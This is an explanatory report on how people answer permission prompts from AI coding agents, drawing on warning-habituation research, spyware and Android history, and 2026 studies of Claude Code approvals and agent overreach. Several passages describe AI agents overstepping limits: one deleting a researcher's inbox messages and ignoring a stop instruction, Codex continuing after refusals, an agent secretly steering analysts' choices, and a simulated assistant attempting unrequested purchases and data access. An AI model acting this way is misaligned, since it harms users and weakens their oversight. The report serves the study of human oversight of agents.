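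A four-second delay on each of 100 daily approvals adds up to less than seven minutes. If the user instead has to type out an address each time, and that takes ten seconds, the total is almost 17 minutes, which most people would probably resent. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues expected typing to be annoying and suggested it only for decisions where a mistake would be especially serious.

Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón (2007) tried two other changes in an email program. The first was to put the answer buttons in random positions so people couldn't click from memory. According to Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, people then ignored warnings less often in risky situations. The second was to tell users that other people could read their answers. Busse and colleagues report that these dialogs resisted habituation in the laboratory, but consider them unrealistic for many uses because they have to be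 tailored to the situation and somebody has to review the answers. The experiment covered a single session, so it didn't show whether people would still feel watched after weeks without hearing from a reviewer.

A preselected answer can make people less careful even without repetition. *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems* (Machuletz and Böhme, 2019) compared cookie dialogs with and without a highlighted default button in an experiment with 150 university students. Students who saw the default button accepted cookies for more purposes, remembered their choice less accurately and regretted it more often. The folder-trust dialogs described earlier, which preselect "trust", may have a similar effect.

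These designs may not help people tell a dangerous request from a safe one. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues mention an earlier study in which they rewrote several warnings. People responded more cautiously but became no better at distinguishing high risk from low. If people became more cautious in this way with an agent, they would refuse legitimate work.

### What this means for agent prompts

Each of an agent's prompts shows a new command or message, but the window, the question and the buttons stay the same. The app-store experiment suggests that new text alone does not keep people reading. The students with the unchanging design also saw different permissions for different apps, yet their refusals fell from 87% to 55%.

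The students in that experiment had an easier task than a developer does in several ways. About 37% of the lists contained a forbidden permission, so the students had frequent practice at refusing. They were looking for four phrases they had learned beforehand, whereas a harmful command can take any form. They also saw only about five lists a day. A developer who gets 20 prompts a day would pass the students' three-week total on the fourth day. Extended to 200 prompts, the experiment's formula would predict that people refuse fewer than 4% of risky requests. Nobody tested that many, and the decline may well level off, so the refusal rate under heavy use is largely unknown.

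In other respects the developer has more reason to be careful, because she risks her own files and her employer's data, while the students lost nothing. According to the doctoral thesis *Improving Computer Security Dialogs* (2014), people take more risks in laboratory experiments than in daily life, and the measured effects of dialogs are usually very small. The direction of these results probably applies to agent prompts, but the percentages don't transfer.

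The carry-over results are a problem for the prompt at a tool's first call. If the developer has spent the morning approving file edits and test runs, her first prompt about mail looks like the ones before it, and she may answer it from habit. A host could reserve a different-looking dialog, with a different way of answering, for the few requests that can do serious damage. This works only while such requests are rare, because users will soon get used to a dialog that appears 30 times a day. The host also has to know which requests are dangerous, and servers' own labels are a poor guide.

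Making the user interact with the key fact raises a similar difficulty, because the host has to know which fact is key. The installation dialog had only one informative field, the publisher. For `send_message`, a host could have required the developer to move the mouse across the recipient's address, which would have drawn her eye to the stranger's name. But in a long shell command, a single character may matter, and the host can't tell which one. Making her type out the whole command would be slow, and she could copy it accurately without understanding it.

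A company could also hold people accountable by reviewing their approvals. If 50 developers each approve 40 requests a day, a reviewer who spends ten seconds on each of the 2,000 approvals would need more than five and a half hours a day. The entries would be similar and nearly all harmless, so she would become habituated too. Reviewing a sample would be more practical, particularly if it focused on actions that are hard to undo.

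Campus Technology quotes Vance advising designers to be "as judicious as possible with the number of warnings" and to add visual novelty second. Fewer prompts give people less to get used to, and dropping harmless ones makes the rest more worth reading. In the example at the start of this section, if the host drops nine out of ten prompts, all of them harmless, one in 1,000 of the remaining prompts is harmful. Reading is then worthwhile if a mistake would waste more than about six hours of work, compared with 56 before. But a developer who can't tell what a command does would still approve the harmful one.

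## Did asking at install time protect people in earlier software?

The closest earlier cases to installing an AI agent tool are the free programs that carried spyware in the 2000s and Android apps until 2015. In both cases, users could find out before installing what the software would do, and the installation went ahead only if they agreed.

### Spyware that disclosed what it did

Many programs that tracked their users or showed them advertising disclosed this in their licence agreements, and American courts usually treated installing the program as acceptance of the terms. Grossklags and Good (2007), in *Empirical studies on software notices to inform policy makers and usability designers*, examined the agreements of 50 popular programs and found them hard to read. They concluded from an experiment with 64 people that users had neither received real notice nor given real consent.

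*Stopping Spyware at the Gate*, a 2005 experiment with 31 people, tested short summaries of the agreements shown at installation. Participants noticed the summaries more often than the full agreements and found them more useful, but the summaries had no significant effect on what they installed. Many regretted their choices once they learned what they had agreed to. In *Study on User Consent and Spyware*, Goldman (2005) wrote that the findings, if correct, destroy "many of the foundational assumptions" of regulators and campaigners against spyware.

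But an experiment with 31 participants can miss a fairly large effect. Good, Grossklags and colleagues (2007), in *Noticing Notice*, repeated the test with 222 people, nearly all of them aged 25 or younger. Participants used an imitation installer for a weather program, a browser toolbar and a file-sharing program, without brand names. Everyone had access to the full licence agreement. One group got nothing else, another also saw a short summary before installing, and a third saw the summary just after installing, with an offer to uninstall. At the end, the researchers showed everyone the summaries and asked whether they would install the programs described. If someone who had installed a program said no, the researchers counted that as regret.

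The table shows how many people in each group installed and kept each program. The regret figures are shares of the whole group, calculated from the researchers' results.

| Program | Outcome | Licence agreement only | Summary before | Summary after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Installed | 70% | 30% | 23% |
| Weather | Installed and regretted it | 69% | 21% | 18% |
| Toolbar | Installed | 91% | 72% | 68% |
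| Toolbar | Installed and regretted it | 34% | 13% | 9% |
| File sharing | Installed | 86% | 31% | 24% |
| File sharing | Installed and regretted it | 70% | 21% | 13% |

The summaries prevented most of the installations people would have regretted, but few of the others. About 56% of the first group installed the toolbar and still wanted it afterwards, compared with 59% in each of the other groups. So the summaries did more than make people generally cautious, which is all some rewritten warnings have done.

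These results probably overstate how well the summaries work, because the researchers measured regret by showing people the same text again, and the participants saw no brand names and had no particular need for a weather program. Even so, 70% of those who saw the summary and installed the weather program anyway said later that they wouldn't want it. They had spent an average of 3.4 seconds on the summary screen, compared with 59 seconds for those who declined, so most of the regret seems to have come from people who didn't read the summary.

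The summary shown after installation held people's attention better. Even those who kept the weather program spent 14.5 seconds on it. Good and colleagues suggest that people don't take in a notice while they are busy installing something, but can once they have finished. They propose that installers delay the irreversible step until the user has seen the warning. For an MCP server, the host would have to withhold access to files and the network until then, because a local server can act as soon as it starts.

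The larger study found that a good notice can change what people install, which partly answers Goldman. The researchers supported the regulators' demands for clearer consent, but warned that prominent notices about everything would weaken the most important ones. Notices also depend on honest disclosure. The researchers could summarise the licence agreements because the spyware companies had disclosed what their programs did. The publisher of a malicious agent tool has every reason to leave out the harmful part, and then even an excellent summary of the publisher's description would be false.

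### Android's permission lists

Early Android phones showed every user something like the short summary. The last page before installation listed what the app could use, such as the phone's location or contacts, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. Google didn't review apps at the time, so it relied on users to judge these lists.

For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and watched another 25 install apps on their own phones. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. Of the 24 people the researchers could classify in the laboratory, four looked at the list of permissions, ten didn't look but knew it existed, and ten didn't know that the page they had just passed contained one. Four in 24 is an imprecise estimate (the 95% confidence interval runs from 5% to 37%), but it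 agrees with the survey, which used a different method and different people.

Of the ten participants who knew about the permission lists but didn't look at them, three volunteered that they used to read them. About 90% of apps triggered a permission warning, so users had many chances to get used to the warnings. One woman had worried about apps that requested her location, until she had installed so many that she stopped caring.

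Many users would have gained little from reading the permissions. In a survey, 302 people each answered multiple-choice questions about three permissions, and only eight got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong one, and about half of the answers contained at least one correct option. But some mistakes mattered, such as those about a permission that let an app place phone calls. This permission appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money". About 35% of respondents knew that it allowed calls, and 32% thought it let the app charge their credit card.

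The permission lists did help a minority. A fifth of the laboratory participants could describe in detail how permissions had led them to cancel an installation. Felt and colleagues suggest that such people could protect others by writing reviews, which 71% of the survey respondents had consulted before their last download. Reviews are a promising idea for tool registries too, though reviewers can warn only about behaviour they can see.

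### Why Android began to ask at the moment of use

The lists had two other problems that better wording would not have solved. Users saw the lists before they had used the app, so they often couldn't tell why it needed a permission. And the only way to refuse one permission was to give up the app. In 2015, Android adopted the approach iPhones already used, asking permission the first time an app tries to reach certain kinds of data. A user who has just tapped "find my nearest stop" can see why the app needs her location.

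Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, tested how well this would suit people's wishes. They lent 36 people modified phones to use as their main phones for a week. The phones recorded 27 million occasions on which an app used a permission, and sometimes saved a screenshot. Afterwards, the researchers showed each participant some of the screenshots, explained what an app had accessed at that moment, and asked whether the participant would have prevented it.

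Participants would have blocked 35% of the 423 requests they judged, and 30 of the 36 participants would have blocked at least one. For about half of the requests they would have blocked, they didn't think the app needed the data to do its job. The old installation page had allowed all of these requests, because participants had accepted the whole list of permissions to get the app.

A phone can't ask every time, however. Apps used the most sensitive permissions 213 times an hour for each participant, or about once every 17 seconds. Asking only once for each app and permission keeps the number of prompts low, but assumes that the first answer holds for later requests. When the researchers had asked the same person twice about the same app and permission, the two answers matched only 51.3% of the time. Somebody who blocked 35% of requests at random would match her own earlier answer

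0.35² + 0.65² ≈ 54.5%

of the time. The first answer was therefore almost useless as a guide to the second.

Agreement rose to 83.5% when the researchers compared only requests with the same visibility, meaning that the participant could tell the app was running both times or neither time. People often accept that a map uses their location while they are looking at it, but object when it does so in the background. Wijesekera and colleagues therefore proposed a separate prompt for each situation, which would have produced about 34 prompts per person in the first week and presumably fewer later.

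The participants were judging past events, and their answers had no consequences for them. In daily life, a refusal can stop an app from working. In an earlier system that Wijesekera and colleagues describe, withholding data or substituting false data broke a third of the apps tested. Wijesekera and colleagues don't report how many pairs of answers the two agreement figures are based on, and the number may be small, because they chose the requests for variety.

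The same problem applies to agents. The developer's "don't ask again" answer for her mail tool may predict whether she would approve the agent's later messages as poorly as the phone users' first answers predicted whether they would approve their apps' later requests.

Asking at the moment of use also lets the developer give reasons for the request. Wijesekera and colleagues cite an experiment by Tan and others in which iPhone users were more likely to grant a request if it included an explanation from the app's developer. A true explanation helps the user decide, but a dishonest developer can write a misleading one.

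### The warnings that people heeded

Browser warnings have a better record. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) counted how people responded to more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox, all of which the user could override. A malware warning appears when a site may infect the computer, and a phishing warning when a site may be trying to trick people, for example into giving away a password. A certificate warning appears when the browser can't verify the site's identity, much like the SSH alarm when a server's key has changed.

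| Warning | Continued to the site in Firefox | Continued to the site in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People turned back more often than they continued at every kind of warning except Chrome's certificate warning. Earlier laboratory studies had found people continuing much more often. In two of them, between 55% and 80% of participants continued past slightly older versions of Firefox's certificate warning. But in one of these two studies, more than 40% of participants said that being in the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

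The field data have weaknesses too. They come from people who had agreed to share usage data, and they don't show whether someone who turned back had understood the warning. Part of the gap between Firefox's and Chrome's certificate warnings comes from how the browsers worked. Firefox remembered a user's decision to accept a site, while Chrome warned her again at every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who leaves one site with a faulty certificate and visits another nine times. The same behavior would mean continuing past 50% of warnings in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also didn't let users open some important sites when their certificates were faulty, which could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers.

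Firefox users on Linux, who tend to be more technical, continued past 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, even though Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. The pattern didn't hold for every warning, but Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled users may take more risks. This is worrying for agent tools, because many people who install them are software developers.

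### What the heeded warnings had in common

People heeded some warnings more than others partly because those warnings were accurate and rare, made a clear recommendation and offered an easy way to go back. The evidence is stronger for some of these features than for others. Install prompts for agent tools mostly lack these features.

**Accuracy.** Both browsers based their malware and phishing warnings on a list of dangerous sites that was almost always right, but certificate warnings were often false alarms. An earlier study cited by Akhawe and Felt found that 20% of the thousand most popular secure sites triggered a certificate warning because they were set up incorrectly. Trust in the warning also seems to matter. The share of Chrome users who continued past malware warnings varied from week to week, between 11.2% and 24.9%. Akhawe and Felt suspect that it rose when a well-known site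 had loaded something, such as an advertisement, from a dangerous address, because users trusted the site more than the warning.

Agent tools compare worst on how selectively they warn people. A browser shows a malware warning because it has evidence against a particular site, whereas a host that asks before starting a new server usually asks about harmless and harmful servers alike. A host could check new tools against a list of known harmful ones and show a strong warning only for those. People would have good reason to believe that warning, but the check would miss any harmful tool that nobody had reported.

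Chrome users continued past 81.8% of warnings for the most common certificate error, which made up 56% of certificate warnings, and 57.4% of warnings for expired certificates, which made up 17.6%. They also clicked through the common error faster, which Akhawe and Felt take as a sign of fatigue. But frequency can't fully explain why people continued past 70% of certificate warnings and 23% of malware warnings, because the two types appeared about equally often to those who saw them. Over about five weeks, Chrome installations that showed any certificate warnings averaged 3.7, and those that showed any malware warnings averaged 2.8.

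Most people probably install agent tools less often than they approve tool calls, so they should be less likely to click through an installation prompt out of habit. The installation prompt loses much of this advantage if it looks like the prompts for tool calls.

**A clear recommendation** is the feature with the best evidence, because Google tested it in an experiment. The company redesigned Chrome's certificate warning to visually promote the safe choice, and the share of users who turned back rose by nearly 30 percentage points in the experiment. After the new warning became standard in Chrome 37, that share rose from 37% to 62%. Merely making the risky choice slower seems less useful. Chrome users overrode malware warnings more often than Firefox users did, even though overriding took two clicks in Chrome and one in Firefox.

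When a host knows nothing about a server, it has little basis for recommending that the user refuse it. But it can at least avoid recommending acceptance. Folder-trust dialogs with "trust" preselected come close to recommending it. Advice to check the publisher is sensible, but few users may follow it if they have to leave the dialog. Users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings.

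Every browser warning in the study let people leave the page with one click, and leaving meant giving up only one website. This can't explain why people heeded some warnings more than others, because all of them had it. But the spyware and Android notices were different, because refusing meant going without a program the user had already chosen. The same is true for most agent tools, and refusing at Claude Code's folder-trust dialog means giving up even more.

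Refusing is easier if there is another way to get the work done. The developer could send her test results herself, for example, or use a server her employer has already checked. Letting her uninstall the tool later helps less, because uninstalling doesn't bring back data the tool has already sent.

### Where the comparison with agent tools breaks down

A notice about spyware could be accurate and fairly complete. If a toolbar reported every page its users visited, one sentence could describe this accurately for everyone who installed it. Android apps were less predictable because they used their permissions at times that surprised people, but the developer had still written the code that controlled this.

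With an agent tool, the model makes much of that decision later. "Sends email from your account" may describe the mail server accurately, but the risk depends on which messages the model writes. Those depend on the task, the texts the model has read and how well it has interpreted them. Neither the publisher nor the host can list these messages in an installation dialog. Even a tool from an honest publisher can therefore do harm that no notice about the tool would have mentioned.

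Agents can give users a much more specific prompt than phones did with a request for "location". Before a message goes out, the host can show its exact recipient and text. But that helps only at the moment of use, and only if the developer hasn't turned the prompt off.

The risk can also grow without any change to the tool the developer approved. Suppose she allows the mail server to send messages when the most sensitive data the agent can read is test results. A month later, she connects a second server that looks up customer records. Each tool does what its description states, and each approval was reasonable when she gave it. Together, however, the tools allow the agent to email customer records to anybody, and neither installation prompt would have described that.

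## What do users of AI agents do with approval prompts?

Evidence about AI agents themselves began to appear in 2026. Much of it comes from Anthropic, which collects usage data on how people answer Claude Code's prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approve 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic mentions the figure while discussing approval fatigue, in which users become less careful when they must answer many prompts. But the figure alone is weak evidence of how careful users are.

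### What an approval rate can prove

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and five of them are harmful. Three users each refuse 70 requests, so all three have an approval rate of 93%.

| User | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything and recognises every threat | 5 | 65 | 0% |
| Refuses at random | 0.35 on average | 69.65 on average | 93% on average |
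| Worries about the wrong things | 0 | 70 | 100% |

The user who refuses at random has the same approval rate as the user who catches all five, but she has about a 70% chance of catching none of them.

If a share *h* of requests is harmful and users refuse a share *r* of all requests, their miss rate is at least

1 − r / h

When *r* is at least as large as *h*, the formula sets no minimum above zero. An approval rate of 93% would prove carelessness if 14% of requests were harmful, because users would have approved at least half of the harmful ones. The real share of harmful requests is probably far smaller. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a model to classify almost a million tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's API. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, and somebody presumably wanted most of those, such as emails to customers.

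Anthropic hasn't broken the 93% down by user or by type of request. If it is a simple share of all prompts, a user who answers 200 a day counts 20 times as much as one who answers ten. Users can also refuse requests for reasons unrelated to danger. The developer in the mail example might refuse a harmless command because she would rather run it herself.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August, users were approving 97% of prompts. Refusals had fallen by more than half, from seven in 100 prompts to three. Anthropic doesn't explain the drop. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have made fewer bad requests, or the mix of users may have changed.

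Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high approval rate suggests many users click by reflex. It notes in support that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they are clearly willing to refuse when they have a reason to. But a plan covers a whole task, which usually has several reasonable solutions, and the user knows which one she wanted, so even a very careful user would reject a much larger share of plans than of single commands.

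The 97% also leaves out every action for which users have turned the prompt off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow programs such as Python, which can run any code and so have practically the same effect. It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those who wrote rules. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had in effect stopped reviewing shell commands. If they are shares of those who wrote rules, about half had. A quarter of interactive sessions also started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

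These choices could bias the approval rate in either direction. Rules for harmless commands remove the easiest requests, so a larger share of the remaining prompts should deserve refusal. But the most impatient users turn prompts off altogether, so the people still answering them are more careful.

### What happened when the dangerous command was known

To measure a miss rate, researchers have to know which requests are harmful. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what they were told was a coding study. The testers used Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved.

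Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The other 86.4% approved the command, which is a very high miss rate for something Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous. (Auto mode, in which a model reviews the actions, blocked 89% of the same commands.)

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation would produce such a decline. This is consistent with Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, which claims that users pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. However, Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the dangerous prompt's position. If it didn't, testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, and some of them may have been careless from the start.

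The same testers' refusal rate for ordinary commands is also missing. If it was also 13.6%, they weren't distinguishing dangerous commands from safe ones. If it was 3%, as it was for Claude Code's users, they refused dangerous commands about four and a half times as often as ordinary ones, which would show some judgement, though they still missed most of the threats.

The testers had none of their own files at stake, so a developer working on her own project would probably be more careful. But the testers also knew that somebody was evaluating them, though not on what. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing manual approval as the default, so an independent replication would be valuable. Still, real users would have to block several times as large a share of such commands as these testers did for the prompt to stop half of them.

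### Approving less and interrupting more

Users can supervise an agent by approving each action, or by letting it work, watching what it does and interrupting when something goes wrong. Anthropic's autonomy study, published in February 2026, measured how both kinds of supervision vary with experience, using data from people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025.

| | Less experienced users | More experienced users |
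|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent's actions run without any manual approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn lasts from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

People may turn off approval prompts because they change how they supervise agents, which is the explanation Anthropic prefers. New users check each step beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when it needs redirecting. Another possible explanation is that people grow careless as they tire of the prompts and get used to an agent that usually behaves well. But if experienced users had simply stopped paying attention, they should interrupt less often.

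The interruption rate nearly doubled with experience, but even experienced users let about 91% of turns run without interrupting. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes that they "don't intervene much more often". Experienced users may also give the agent longer and harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. Longer turns give users more chances to interrupt, so the rate per turn could rise even if users watched no more closely.

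A model sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason was to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% of cases the user had enough help to continue alone, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they changed the requirements. Stopping a dangerous action wasn't among the common reasons, though some of the corrections may have done so. The interruptions therefore show that people were following the work, but not that they would have noticed a harmful tool call.

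Anthropic doesn't report how often users interrupt in sessions where everything runs without approval, which would help to decide between the two readings. If most of the extra interruptions come from those sessions, people are supervising by interrupting instead of by approving actions. If most come from sessions with prompts, some users are supervising closely and others hardly at all.

Following the same people over time would also help. The study was published only about five months after the sign-up date, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged roughly five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from the others from the start. Anthropic adds that the product requires approval by default, so part of the change may come from new users gradually finding the settings they had always wanted.

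Watching an agent works best when its mistakes can be undone. If the agent makes a bad edit to a project under version control, the developer can interrupt it and restore the file. If it emails customer records to a stranger, interrupting it a few seconds later doesn't recall the message. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise this way because people can test and review it before release. Watching also takes sustained attention during long turns. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch a screen that long. In its later post on containment, Anthropic acknowledges that such supervision is fallible too, since the user must be technical and attentive enough to notice when the agent goes off course. It expects this to become harder as people run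 several agents at once.

The data thus support the claim that experienced users review fewer individual actions. They don't show that watching catches more harmful ones.

### What developers say they do

Usage data record clicks but not what people were thinking. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed others about the same topics. Of the 115 valid survey respondents, 107 answered the questions about permissions.

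| Statement about permission requests | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Reads them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skims them | 33.6% |
| Approves by default | 20.6% |
| Refuses to give blanket permission and prefers to be asked each time | 22.4% |
| Has become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Checks requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Checks unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |

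The first three shares add up to more than 100%, so some people must have chosen more than one answer. The same person might skim routine requests and read unusual ones. Because of this overlap, the sample doesn't divide neatly into people who read requests carefully and people who don't.

Interview participants gave several of the reasons discussed earlier for approving without reading. One had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another said that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster. A third said that with a delivery due in three hours, they would read nothing, test the result and ship it. The first sounds like habituation, while the others could reflect a judgement that reading takes too much time. Salerno and colleagues argue that because people approve for such different reasons, hosts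 shouldn't treat repeated approval as proof that users want the same decision made for them in future.

The best evidence that users handle approval prompts sensibly is that 76.6% say they check riskier requests more closely. If they do, an overall approval rate of 93% or 97% may be fairly harmless, because they click through test runs and file reads but stop to check deletions.

There are good reasons to doubt these percentages, however. People tend to describe themselves as more conscientious than they are, and they can't report ignoring a request if they didn't notice they were doing it. Salerno and colleagues think more people have probably become less careful than the 33.6% who admit it. Some of the survey answers are also hard to reconcile. 70.1% of respondents said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. And 73% believed they fully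 understood what their agents do, while almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves at length, described partial or no understanding.

Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report from October 2026, describes an experiment in which 50 analysts evaluated a fictional farm programme with Claude Code. For each of four choices of method, the agent secretly favoured one of two reasonable options, picked at random. The analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with an expected 50% without influence. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, but only 15% mentioned that the arguments came from the AI. People who approve an agent's requests may be similarly unaware of how little they decided for themselves, although the experiment didn't test approval prompts.

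The sample is another weakness. The researchers recruited volunteers through professional contacts, Reddit and other social media, which probably attracted people with strong opinions about agents. Eight people who hadn't noticed agents asking for permission skipped the questions in the table. That was sensible for a survey about permission requests, but some of those eight may have been the least attentive users.

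Refusing a request also didn't always stop the agent. One interviewee refused several of Codex's requests while debugging, then found that it had stopped asking but was still working. It may have found an acceptable alternative, but the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach was consistent with the reason for the refusal. Salerno and colleagues suggest that users should be able to rule out a whole approach, such as anything that requires their password, and not just one command.

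### Which threats people recognise

Checking riskier requests more carefully helps only if people recognise them as risky. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports on a browser game that tested this. Players approved or refused a coding agent's commands against the clock. Over more than 40,000 rounds, they made about 409,000 decisions, many more than in the survey. Roughly 34% of the commands they saw were threats.

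The average player missed about one threat in three. In 7% of rounds, the player approved everything.

| Type of threat | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Obviously destructive, such as deleting the whole disk | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system, such as adding a scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running untrusted code | 33.4% |
| Reading things outside the task, such as stored passwords and keys | 35.0% |

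Players did well when the danger was visible in the command itself, but they missed threats about three times as often when a command only read a file that contained secrets. Yet almost all survey respondents (98.1%) said they were more willing to allow actions that only read, while 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Both preferences apply to a command that reads a password file, and a person may approve it if they notice that it only reads before they notice which file.

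The command that players missed most often ran one of the project's own scripts. The script's name looked routine, and 64.7% of players approved the command, even though the agent's log directly above the prompt showed that the script would send data to an outsider. Across three commands of this kind, where players had to look outside the prompt to find the threat, they missed 52.5%, compared with 28.4% for the other threats that sent data out or ran untrusted code.

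Players also refused many harmless commands. They blocked 45% of requests to delete a folder of build output, which a developer can rebuild, and 59% of requests to use a company's internal package registry. Only 20.8% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Even blocking a fifth would be too much for daily work. A developer who refused that share of her agent's harmless requests would approve about 80% of requests, far below Claude Code's approval rate of 93% or 97%.

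Several features of the game make its miss rates a poor estimate for real work:

- The clock pushed players to answer quickly. A wrong answer also froze the game for a few seconds, which gave them a reason to be careful that real prompts lack.
- The players were volunteers, many of whom probably came from the technology forum Hacker News, where the game attracted attention. They had no files of their own to lose. Some may have played more than once and learned the threats.
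- With threats making up 34% of commands, suspicion paid off about every third time. In real work, a user may approve hundreds of requests before a harmful one appears.
- Players knew that their task was to find threats. A developer's task is to finish her software.

The clock probably raised the miss rate, while the frequent threats and clear instructions probably lowered it. A comparison with Anthropic's testers suggests that frequent threats and clear instructions can make a very large difference. The players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, while the testers, who faced a single dangerous command among ordinary ones, approved 86.4%. The commands and the people differed, so the exact gap is only a rough guide. But most players could evidently recognise a blatant threat when they were looking for one, so the testers are more likely to have approved such commands because they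 weren't looking for threats than because they didn't understand the commands.

Misses also rose towards the end of a round, after players had improved over the first few commands. Wauters sees signs of fatigue but points out that players may have hurried as their time ran out. A round contained only about ten decisions on average, which gives a habit very little time to form. The behaviour of Anthropic's testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts is better evidence for the effect of repetition.

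### The missing evidence on installing tools

None of these studies tested the prompts for installing an MCP server or a skill, or for trusting a project folder. They all examined how users respond to an agent's requests once it is working. This is a serious gap, because the approval at installation matters most for a local server.

The game comes closest, because its category with the 33.4% miss rate includes packages whose names imitate well-known ones. But Wauters combines them with commands that send data out, so there is no separate result for the packages. The players also judged a package that the agent had proposed, whereas someone who installs a mail server has usually gone looking for one and wants it to work. In the practitioner study, package installation came up among the things that worry people or deserve more attention, but Salerno and colleagues didn't observe anyone installing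 anything.

Anthropic sees reason for optimism about developers because they can read shell commands and "already run npm install from untrusted sources several times a week". But installing software often doesn't mean they are good at recognising harmful packages. It may even have taught them to accept without checking, since nearly every installation goes well.

The results for tool calls may overstate or understate how well users judge installation prompts. Installation prompts are rarer, and users may be willing to think when choosing a new tool. But they have to judge a publisher and a program they don't know, which is harder than judging a command that deletes a disk.

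Researchers could measure this directly by giving developers a task that needs a new server and offering several with realistic descriptions, including a harmless imitation of a malicious server. They would record which servers people installed, what they checked first, and whether they chose worse after an hour of answering routine prompts. Host developers could also publish how often users decline a project's servers or remove a server soon after adding it. But like the 93%, those counts would be weak evidence about safety unless somebody also determined which servers were harmful.

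## Is it safer to approve each action, each tool or a standing rule?

If the developer approves the mail server at installation, she answers only one prompt, although she doesn't yet know what the agent will use the server for. If she approves each message, she can see the recipient and the text, but she has to answer a prompt every time. A standing rule spares her some of those prompts, but she has to write it before seeing the messages it will cover.

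Suppose an agent has *A* tools and makes *N* calls. Approving each tool takes *A* decisions, and approving each call takes *N*. With *R* standing rules, the number of decisions is

R + qN

where *q* is the share of calls for which the rules tell the host to ask. With five tools, 200 calls, ten rules and *q* = 0.1, the user makes 5, 200 or 30 decisions. If her rules mostly say "ask", *q* is close to 1 and she saves almost nothing.

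The three approaches also protect against different things. Only the decision at installation can stop a local server from reading her files on its own, while prompts and rules can catch an agent that misuses a server that isn't malicious.

A standing rule is also stronger than an instruction to the agent, because the host checks the rule before the call runs, whereas the model can ignore an instruction. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

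### An experiment with three schemes

Yan recruited US residents who didn't work in software and asked them to supervise a simulated assistant through one scripted day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, and the day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning that they went beyond what the user had asked for. The assistant tried to:

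- call the airport to confirm the flight
- add travel insurance for $12
- permanently delete an old work timesheet
- read recent bank transactions
- post publicly that the user was travelling
- buy a $25 airport lounge pass
- read private messages

Participants first said how they wanted the assistant to behave in eight example situations. Then they used one of three schemes. In one, they approved or refused each action. In another, a language model had reviewed the actions in advance. It let eight run and passed ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach.

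The third group wrote their own standing rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Each rule could be "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never". Five of the required actions, such as looking up the travel time, fell outside these categories and ran without a prompt.

| | Approving every action | Model review, then prompts | Participants' own rules |
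|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on decisions, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

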